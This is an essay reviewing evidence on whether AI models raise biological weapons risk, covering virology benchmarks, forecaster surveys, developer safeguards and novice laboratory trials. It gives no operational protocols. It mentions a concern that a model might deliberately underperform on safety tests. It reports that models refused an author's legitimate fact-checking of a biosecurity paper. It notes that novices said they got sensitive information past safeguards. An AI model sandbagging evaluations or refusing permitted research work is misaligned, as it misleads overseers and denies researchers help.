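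The first objection from Peppin and colleagues, that the studies are too small to detect a moderate effect, counts equally against their own conclusion that a model "does not meaningfully increase the risk". They also describe every study with an internet comparison as finding a non-significant increase, although their own table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear and RAND found a slight decrease. They quote the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which puts the burden of proof on whoever warns of danger. Several of them worked for Cohere or Mistral, which develop language models. But they also write that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible, and call it a future risk rather than an immediate threat.

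A month later, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) offered a different explanation for the thin literature. Much of the key evidence about attackers and their technical bottlenecks is confidential, and testing is often prohibited, so a reviewer who reads only published papers will miss some of the evidence. This is a fair point, but the confidential evidence can't settle the matter either, because outsiders can't weigh what they aren't allowed to see.

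*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, responds to the objection about missing steps. It argues that testing knowledge is worthwhile even if equipment or materials are the real bottleneck. Laboratory automation and outsourcing may ease that bottleneck, some knowledge helps people get around the other barriers, and knowledge of a worse threat raises the expected harm even if the barriers stay the same. These are good reasons to measure what models know, but they do not establish how much a given score should change anyone's estimate of the risk, which Peppin and colleagues asked for. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) later took up the problem of converting capability evaluations into risk assessments.

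### What past weapons programmes lacked

More fundamentally, researchers who study the history of biological weapons doubted that a lack of information had stopped earlier programmes.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a weapon that a Soviet institute in Russia designed and then sent to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, for production. The factory had trained staff, state support, samples, and detailed protocols that were better than any instructions a chatbot would give, but it still could not make the weapon. Scientists from the institute had to come and work with the staff, and it then took three more years of experiments to adapt the process to the local equipment and conditions. The whole effort took five years, and the result was not identical to the original.

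Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains this by distinguishing several kinds of tacit knowledge. Individuals have skills they may not know they are using. Teams have knowledge that no single member holds, which disappears when the team breaks up. Organisations have habits that help or hinder learning, and those of secret programmes tend to hinder it, because they keep people apart to avoid detection. An AI model that gives step-by-step advice supplies none of this, and a beginner cannot tell when the advice is wrong.

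Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, summarise similar findings by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel on American, Soviet and Iraqi programmes. Each stage, from research to production to testing, needed different teams that could work together. Marris and colleagues were writing about synthetic biology, which many people then expected to make it easy for amateurs to build weapons. They searched several influential policy reports for the term "tacit knowledge" and found it in none of them. One article that did discuss it treated it as a barrier that better technology would soon remove. In more recent writing, Vogel still considers AI-assisted weapons development a distant possibility.

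The AI studies partly supported the historians. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous information was already online, and concluded that laboratory access and expertise were more likely than information to be the bottleneck. Mouton and colleagues cite a database in which only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years involved a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero. If attackers lacked only information, one would expect more attempts, though the low number must also reflect how few people want to try.

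Other researchers draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same failures. Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) recounts a theory that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed partly because its lead scientist, a trained virologist, misunderstood a basic fact about the organism he was using. A chatbot could have corrected this misunderstanding in a sentence. Unlike a search engine, it can point out things a user did not know to ask about.

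*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Brent and McKelvey cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and contend that much of what makes such projects succeed can be put into words. They also questioned three 2024 models and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for a difficult virology task. RAND published the paper less than two years after the study by Mouton and colleagues.

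The bomb-maker's case shows that an outsider can master difficult technical work. But making an explosive is a different skill from working with living organisms, and Brent and McKelvey did not report that anyone had followed the models' guidance in a laboratory. The Soviet case shows that written instructions were not enough for factory production, which is demanding work that a small group might not attempt. It does not show how much interactive advice would help someone doing easier work. Researchers began running experiments that could answer that question in 2025.

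### From attack plans to laboratory skills

OpenAI was already broadening its tests by the time Peppin and colleagues published. They report that its 2024 assessment of the o1 models covered a range of biological tasks, including troubleshooting laboratory protocols. OpenAI found that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but rated the risk as limited because the models could not replace hands-on skill. In June 2025, Fortune reported that OpenAI expected some successors to o3 to reach the "high" risk level in its safety framework. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI then gave ChatGPT Agent that rating because it might meaningfully help novices.

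In January 2024, OpenAI wrote that nobody knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and there was still no agreed answer when it made the 2025 decision. Developers still use planning exercises, but no longer rely on them alone. Virologists wrote harder tests of what the models knew about practical laboratory work, and other researchers tested what novices could do in a laboratory with a model's advice.

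## Tests written by virologists and the decisions based on them, 2025 to 2026

The attack-planning studies had graded written plans. In April 2025 the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which tests knowledge closer to bench work with questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. By the end of the year, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all cited SecureBio's tests in their safety documents, and the VCT had come up throughout a US congressional hearing on AI and biology.

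### Questions from the bench

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), Ho and Berg of the research group Epoch AI reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies. They explain that the VCT's questions often combine text with images and often depend on tacit knowledge, and that nobody should be able to find the answers online. They considered the VCT much more informative than the other two public benchmarks that developers reported most often. One of these, LAB-Bench, includes questions that ask the model to find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. The other, WMDP, reminded them of a science quiz.

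SecureBio asked each virologist questions from their own sub-areas and let them use the internet. They averaged 22.1 percent. If the questions hadn't been matched to their expertise, a low average might only have shown that virologists know little about viruses they don't study.

The best models of late 2026 score about 61 percent, nearly three times the experts' score, and the marking helps to explain the gap. On some questions, SecureBio gives credit only if the test-taker selects every correct answer. Suppose such a question has five statements, each of which may be true or false. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole question right about 22 percent of the time (0.74⁵). At just under 91 percent per statement, the score is about 61 percent. All-or-nothing marking therefore turns a moderate difference in reliability into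 a large difference in score. The models do not have three times the experts' knowledge, but the difference still matters because one wrong step can ruin an experiment.

The test measures how well somebody diagnoses a problem from a description alone. In a laboratory, virologists can also repeat the experiment, change one condition or show the result to a colleague, so a score of 22 percent does not mean that they fail to solve four out of five problems in their work.

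### Scores in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61 percent on the VCT, level with Claude Opus 5.5 at the top of the chart. The expert baseline is 21.6 percent. The model also scored about 61 percent on a second version of the test, which SecureBio designed to be harder to pass by shortcuts, such as picking the right option from clues in its wording. The matching scores suggest that shortcuts do not explain much of the result.

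Scores are no longer rising quickly or on every test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the VCT, but lower on a molecular biology test and on World-Class Biology, which covers highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio saw no step change in ability. Comparison with people has also become less useful, because in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* a model from June 2026 already beats every human expert on each of the four knowledge tests, scoring about 54 percent on the VCT.

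SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores, so the scores measure what a model knows when it answers, not how much help a member of the public would get. Leaving out refusals also makes some models hard to compare, because it raises the score of any model that tends to refuse the harder questions. In another assessment, SecureBio noted that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35 and 90 percent of the questions on two related tests and scored highly on the rest.

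SecureBio's scientists also questioned a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that had no safeguards. They judged that it gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both beneficial and harmful uses, but still needed human input because its judgement was limited. Their assessment is useful because written tests provide little evidence about what specialists gain from a model. As usual with expert red-teaming, there was no control group.

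### What would a high score mean? A survey of forecasters

Peppin and colleagues had asked how much a given score should change estimates of the risk. One way to find out is to ask people before they know the score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 59 percent reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab research, and 78 percent had a doctorate.

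The institute asked participants for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then asked again for thirteen hypothetical scenarios in which language models had gained some ability. The median expert estimate rose from 0.3 percent to 1.5 percent in several scenarios, including one in which a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Over ten years, a constant annual rate of 0.3 percent would mean about a 3 percent chance of at least one such epidemic, and a rate of 1.5 percent would mean about a 14 percent chance.

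*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, reports that most participants expected a model to match a top team of virologists on the test only after 2030. It also reports that the institute and SecureBio then had teams of virologists take the test, and found that o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025.

It is tempting to conclude that experts now think the risk is 1.5 percent a year. They did not say that. A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely an event E is if some condition C turns out to be true, and it has to fit with the person's other estimates:

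P(E) = P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C)

If P(E) is 0.3 percent and P(E | C) is 1.5 percent, then P(C) can be at most 0.3 ÷ 1.5, or 20 percent. Anyone who gave both median answers must have thought it unlikely that a model would match the virologists in time. (Group medians don't have to obey this rule exactly, but most participants did think so.) Once C happens, that person should raise their estimate of E to 1.5 percent only if C is all they have learned. But they have also learned that C happened about five years early, and that the model was a chatbot they may have used themselves. One participant might conclude that AI is advancing dangerously fast, and another that the test was easier than it looked and is therefore weaker evidence of danger.

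The forecast also does not show that a good VCT score causes risk. A participant may have raised the estimate because they thought other technologies that help attackers would probably also have advanced if models could match virologists by early 2026.

It is also nearly impossible to check, because a year without an epidemic is likely whether the annual risk is 0.3 percent or 1.5 percent. It would take about 250 such years in a row for the evidence to favour the lower figure over the higher by 20 to 1.

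The survey still has some value because participants said the test would matter before they knew the result. Many people dismiss a test once a machine has passed it, and that is harder to do when experts have said in advance that it matters. But the participants' forecasts of AI progress were badly wrong, and people who misjudged what models could already do may also have misjudged what would follow from it. Forecasts can also go down in response to evidence. Most participants in a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, lowered their estimates slightly after seeing results from a laboratory trial with novices.

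The 2025 participants were fairly optimistic about safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a particular live virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 percent. This fell to 0.4 percent if developers protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Because that estimate combines both measures, developers cannot use it to judge how much their own safeguards would achieve, and it holds only if those safeguards work. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol after its limited release, the model refused 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90 percent.

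### Building a risk estimate from its parts

Righetti tried to connect capability tests to risk in a different way, breaking the risk of an attack by one person or a very small group into six parameters: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus, the share who would be stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack would start an epidemic, and the number of deaths. Unlike a single forecast, this shows the reasoning, so a reader who distrusts the answer can see which parameter to dispute.

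Righetti assumed that AI enabled an additional 10 percent of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus of a certain complexity, and helped attackers write satisfactory plans. Under these assumptions, the model's estimate of the annual probability of an epidemic from such an attack rose from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. Five superforecasters and six subject experts reviewed the model, and their median estimates rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

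These estimates are close to the survey's figures but very uncertain. Righetti's 90 percent range is 0.02 to 1.4 percent before AI help and 0.15 to 13 percent after it, so the two ranges overlap. Righetti also notes that experts have used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached very different conclusions. The Forecasting Research Institute helped run Righetti's forecasting survey, so the agreement with the survey's figures is not independent confirmation.

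More importantly for the VCT, Righetti's model needs the share of people who could make a virus with AI help. Measuring that share requires watching people try, and the VCT tests only the AI's own knowledge. A developer that had only VCT scores in 2025 would have had to guess the most important input to Righetti's model.

### Safeguards for what nobody could rule out

Developers had to choose protections before that number was available. Anthropic's policy requires a stronger set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), if a model reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to give novices significant help with biological weapons. It also requires them if Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below such a threshold.

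Anthropic had concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need the stronger protections. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with them, although it had not yet decided whether the model required them. Anthropic said Opus 4 had clearly done better than its predecessor on the most important tests, so the company could no longer rule out the need. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's leaders, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

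The safeguards included separate AI classifiers that monitored prompts and answers and blocked a limited class of harmful material. Anthropic designed them to stop extended help with making a weapon, not single facts that anyone could look up. It also used more than a hundred security controls to protect the model's weights from theft, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers needed a moderate amount of extra computing power and would sometimes block legitimate questions. It said it might relax the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

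OpenAI followed in July with a "High" rating for ChatGPT Agent, a model that can carry out multistep tasks. It said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and that it was taking a precautionary approach. It used almost the same words for GPT-5. The headline of Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) presented a risk that OpenAI could not rule out as an established one, although the article itself was more cautious.

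Outsiders had trouble judging either decision. Ho and Berg estimated that benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. The companies described their remaining tests so briefly that readers mostly had to take the results on trust. In one Anthropic trial of attack planning, the control group averaged 25 percent, and the company had defined "significant additional risk" as five times the control group's score. Taken literally, that threshold is 125 percent, and Anthropic did not explain whether scores could go that high. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed marking scheme could help an attacker, but the company could have published the range of possible scores without that risk.

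At least these companies published something. Ho and Berg found no information about biological testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

OpenAI's wording later became firmer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, treats all three models in the family as High, including the smallest and cheapest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November conclusion that both new models "meet" the High threshold, with no mention of missing evidence. Biology scores had not jumped in the meantime. Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews system cards, observes that results on the High-level tests slipped slightly, and worries that a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly. OpenAI seems to have gradually turned a precautionary label into a finding, and it would help readers if the company said which evidence had settled the question.

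The companies have also begun to consider more capable attackers. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for tests of High capability and of Critical, the level above it.

### Unpublished results and a simulated laboratory

According to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), OpenAI also ran several kinds of test on GPT-6.2 that are new to people who follow the field. For one of them, Bio-Probe, seven academics supplied 21 unpublished experimental results from 2025 or 2026. The model reads the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

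A model can't have memorised unpublished results, so the test avoids the problem of leaked answers. It also measures something closer to scientific judgement than recall. But 21 results is a very small sample. If a model predicted 15 correctly (71 percent), its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 90 percent, so it might be no better than a coin toss. Several results from the same academic may also be similar, which would make the effective sample even smaller. OpenAI calls the test exploratory and uses it to assess whether a model could help researchers choose which hypotheses to test.

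Another test measured how much of a laboratory project the model could carry out in simulation. Sequitur Research, an outside group, asked it to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on the results, work that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to operate instruments, handle samples and recover from mistakes without further guidance. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, so the test provides little evidence about what someone could do in a garage. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not yet have a threshold for a concerning score, and nobody had agreed beforehand how to interpret the result.

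OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for dangerous new ideas with a version of the model that had no safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. This is reassuring about that kind of attacker, but it says less about what a skilled attacker could get from the same model, because the experts deliberately held back their own expertise. OpenAI also published no details that others could check.

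### What a score measures

In *What Did We Actually Measure*, Batalis (2026) argues that AI evaluations are experiments and that people should read them the way scientists read a paper. Batalis, a biochemist at a Georgetown University research centre, learned in graduate school to ask what researchers had measured and which claims those measurements support. For example, if researchers find less of a protein in treated cells, they can't tell from the amount alone whether the cells are making less of it or breaking it down faster.

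Batalis applies this to multiple-choice tests. Many people who could not name the capital of Laos would pick Vientiane from a list that also offered London, Paris and Rome. Similarly, finding errors inserted into a published protocol does not show that a model can help someone whose own experiment has failed.

The second example applies less to the VCT than to LAB-Bench, because the VCT's questions are about realistic failures. The first still applies to some extent, because the question writer has already described the problem and supplied the candidate answers. But recognizing the right answer can't explain all the high scores, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68 percent on World-Class Biology, which has no list of options.

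Tests based on images chosen for scientific papers may also miss the failed experiments, ambiguous pictures and conflicting observations of daily laboratory work, according to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. For this reason, OpenAI used raw data to build the benchmark of 100 routine wet-lab tasks it published in November 2026.

Batalis does not regard any of this as a criticism of the tests, since no single experiment has to answer every question. SecureBio largely agrees. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, its researcher Bryce Cai explains that each test should measure one specific capability and that the tests should work as a set. A set helps, but several written tests can share a blind spot. SecureBio also says that how scores translate into real-world risk is an open question. Turner, who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence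 research, introduces a review paper mainly about this question in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026).

Ho and Berg considered low scores reassuring, but they did not consider high scores strong evidence that amateurs could build weapons. They gave the VCT more credit than other tests, though, because it is so hard and practical.

Ho and Berg also weigh two objections from people who doubt the danger. One is that much tacit knowledge is physical skill, which written tests don't measure. Ho and Berg accept this, but reply that virologists who discuss the risk don't treat physical skill as clearly the most important barrier. The other objection is that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. They reply that quite a lot of people already have access to one. In Righetti's model, there are about 150,000 wet-lab biologists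 with doctorates. Many of them would need less help from AI, though, so this reply shifts the concern away from novices, who were the focus of the 2025 thresholds.

### Precaution or demonstrated harm

Peppin and colleagues set a standard for claims that AI increases biological risk: a sound threat model and a robust method of testing it. The VCT meets only part of that standard. It is a more serious test of practical knowledge than anything they had reviewed, but it doesn't show that a model's help enables anyone to do something they couldn't do before.

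Precaution also has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Turner tried to use AI agents to check the facts in the review paper, but nearly every model refused at some point because the subject was biosecurity. Turner gave up and checked everything by hand. This was a minor inconvenience for one author, but biosecurity researchers, whose work is meant to reduce the danger, are among the people most likely to trigger such refusals.

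Ho and Berg agree with much of the sceptics' case but still conclude that Anthropic was largely justified, because the tests had made it plausible, though they had not shown, that Opus 4 could help an amateur build a weapon, and better evidence would take time to collect. Their conclusion seems right for the decisions of 2025, since the possible harm was enormous and the safeguards were narrow and the company could remove them. Demonstrated harm is a good standard for a published claim that AI has made attacks more likely, but a poor one for a content filter, because the clearest demonstration would be an attack.

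It is hard to know when to stop applying the precautionary rule. A developer that adds safeguards because it cannot rule out a capability needs some result that would rule it out. Low scores on the VCT could once have done that, but models now score far above the experts, and later models are unlikely to score low enough to be reassuring. Unless another kind of test can show that a model's help makes no practical difference, each new model will keep its predecessor's label.

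A trial in a physical laboratory could in principle provide such a result. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had funded longer-term studies of laboratory skill and tacit knowledge. Ho and Berg thought such trials would be too expensive to repeat for every release, but that developers might run them every six months or so. They also warned that a trial could overstate AI's help if the task were too simple, and understate it if participants had less time and determination than a real attacker.

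## The laboratory trial with novices and the dispute over it, 2025 to 2026

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a trial in which 153 beginners spent eight weeks in a laboratory, half of them with access to AI models that already outscored most virologists on written tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that people with AI were no more likely to finish the main sequence of tasks than people with only the internet. Researchers still disagree about whether the obstacle was the beginners' lack of practical skill, the way they used the AI, or the AI's mistakes.

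### Eight weeks without a teacher

The trial had five tasks, which stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and using cells to produce a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in handling tiny volumes of liquid and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The organisers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so no participant carried one project from start to finish.

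Most participants were undergraduates, about half of them in subjects related to biology, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked four hours a day, five days a week. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. Participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

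After everyone took a four-hour class in using AI, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers switched off. The organisers blocked the internet group from using AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. In exit surveys, four people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI for study help, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

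Participants knew which group they were in, but the people who scored their work did not. Two couriers who did no scoring collected samples under coded names and mixed the two groups' samples together. Hong and colleagues had also preregistered the trial, publishing the main outcome they would measure and the test they planned to use before it began. Marcus had wanted OpenAI to do this in 2024. Among other later changes, Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because participants had received too little material to reach it. They did so before they knew who was in which group, and disclosed the change.

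An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security commented on the design and approved publication of the results after considering whether it was safe. Its members included representatives of two funders and Kathleen Vogel, the scholar of past weapons programmes who regards AI-assisted weapons development as a distant prospect. People who disagreed about the danger therefore helped shape the test before anyone knew the result, which makes the result harder for either side to dismiss.

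### Few people finished

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Five people in the internet group did so, and four in the AI group.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.192 |
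| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.759 |

All the tests were one-sided, like OpenAI's in 2024, and none of these differences is statistically significant.

The best evidence that AI helped comes from the cell culture task. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5 percent of the internet group (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, reasoning that each measured a different skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four tasks after the warm-up would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125, and this result would not have been significant.

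Success was concentrated in a few people. In the internet group, 14 people completed the cloning task and nine produced the virus. Five did both, when only one or two would be expected if success at the two tasks were unrelated. Participants who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were also more likely to succeed at cell culture. This matters for a threat model because an average doesn't show how AI affects the most able beginners, and the nine who produced the virus are far too few to study separately.

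### What the trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues had expected much higher success rates. They predicted that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks, and chose a sample size that would give them a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference. They overestimated success most for cloning, which they assumed 58.5 percent of the internet group would complete.

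With so few people finishing, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. Let p₁ be the completion rate in the internet group, p₂ the rate in the AI group, and n the number of people in each. By a standard approximation, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference when

p₂ − p₁ = (1.64 + 0.84) × √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

With p₁ = 0.066 and n = 76, p₂ comes to about 0.20, three times the internet group's rate. Hong and colleagues did not publish this rough calculation, but it fits their estimates of a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant result. If AI had doubled the completion rate, the expected number was only about ten.

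The trial still gives some evidence against a large effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in completion runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had assumed a gain of 10 percentage points in an earlier risk model. A gain that large looks unlikely for mid-2025 models, at least for undergraduates with eight weeks. A developer could not use this trial to show that its model gave no practical help, because the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the completion rate, which would be serious.

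### Partial progress

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from broad assumptions and revises them using the data. The model treats the tasks as related, so a benefit in cell culture is some evidence of a benefit in the others. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95 percent chance of being in that range if the model is right. They estimated an 85.5 percent probability that AI helped at all.

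For the full core sequence, the model's estimate was 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79. That shift depends on assuming that AI helps with different tasks to a similar degree. If AI is good at explaining cell culture but bad at planning a cloning experiment, results from cell culture are weak evidence about cloning. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the results, and they label it post-hoc.

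They then divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a few stronger people in one group would put it ahead at many steps at once. The count also depends on where the steps fall. At the preregistered halfway mark for virus production, the AI group was very slightly behind (13.0 against 13.2 percent), and the later list used an easier mark at that point. A modest benefit is still the most natural interpretation, because the AI group also started more tasks and got further in them.

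Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 percent never uploaded an image, even though a photo would have been an obvious way to ask what had gone wrong with a dish of cells. Heavier users did no better at cell culture than light users. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Between the second week and the last, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

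### The same models on a screen

Another trial using some of the same models had a very different headline result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, including the Virology Capabilities Test, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat the experts on three of the four tests with an expert baseline.

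The gain is less dramatic in absolute terms than as a multiple. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to about 17 percent, as the blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out. (Those rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the published multiple probably includes a statistical adjustment.) Several of the tests use all-or-nothing marking, which also increases the difference, as it does in the comparison between models and virologists. If a question has five statements, judging 70 percent of them correctly instead of 55 percent would be enough to produce this rise.

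The sample was also small where it mattered most, with only ten people without a science background answering the written questions. They alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who could program, did the coding problems, usually one each. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which few real beginners would have. Participants also found a few of the questions online.

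Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often scored higher than beginners using them. They conclude that people were not using the AI as well as they could, which agrees with what Hong and colleagues saw in the laboratory. The result also shows how little the person had to contribute, because a beginner can copy the model's answer on a written test. Much of the measured uplift is therefore the model's own score. Scale Labs, which ran the study with SecureBio and two universities, describes AI as sometimes approximating in hours what takes years of study. That is true of answering the questions but not of the practical training those years also include.

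Nearly 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This finding agrees with the 2023 MIT exercise, but it is self-reported.

### A pilot that was too easy

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested physical skills on a much smaller scale than Active Site did. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes how ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to make a protein, which takes about three days. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. A final chemical test confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without.

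The final difference of one person is almost no evidence that AI helped, because a gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur half the time if it had no effect. Specialists had also helped anyone who got stuck, which narrows any difference between the groups. The researchers called the work a pilot and said it was too small to establish an effect.

Their observations of how the AI failed are more useful. In an early version of the study, volunteers talked to a form of ChatGPT that could see and hear, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model did not make this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down. A written test probably would not reveal either problem.

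In the Los Alamos pilot, most of the control group could do the task, so there was little room for AI to improve on their results. The Active Site trial had the opposite problem, because almost nobody could finish and a modest improvement would have meant only a few more people finishing.

### What the experts had expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them.

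| Median forecast of people completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 participants | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off, and the biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. This ranking is only suggestive. The sample included just 17 virologists, and the difference between them and everyone else was not statistically significant for either group in the trial (p = 0.065 and p = 0.179). When the institute repeatedly redrew its sample at random to test the ranking, the order stayed the same a little over 75 percent of the time.

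The virologists' mistake was also mainly about beginners. They greatly overestimated how many would succeed without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work was when they started. But their median forecast of the success rate was about a third higher with AI than without it, while the superforecasters' was twice as high. The virologists' ratio is closer to the trial's pooled estimate. Ratios of medians are crude, but these are a reason not to conclude that laboratory experience makes people worse at judging AI.

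Three months later, 65 of the participants learned the results and gave new estimates of the risk that humans would cause a major outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The institute wrote in its summary that most forecasters lowered their estimates slightly, but it counted 26 who lowered them, 30 who left them unchanged and nine who raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The estimates also moved closer together, which the institute takes as a sign of growing consensus. But participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so some may simply have moved toward the group.

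The institute also asked participants what future trial results would change their minds. If 25 percent of people with AI finished the core tasks and only 5 percent of those without it did, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7 percent. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would roughly double their estimate of the risk, which suggests that participants saw laboratory skill as one of several obstacles. They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7 percent for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11 percent for one in 2030. Participants in the institute's earlier survey had badly underestimated AI progress, so this forecast may also be too low.

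### Was it the hands or the advice?

One explanation for the result is that AI can supply information but not hands-on skill. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND challenged this explanation after reviewing the participants' chat logs and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focused on cloning, the one task in which the AI group had done worse.

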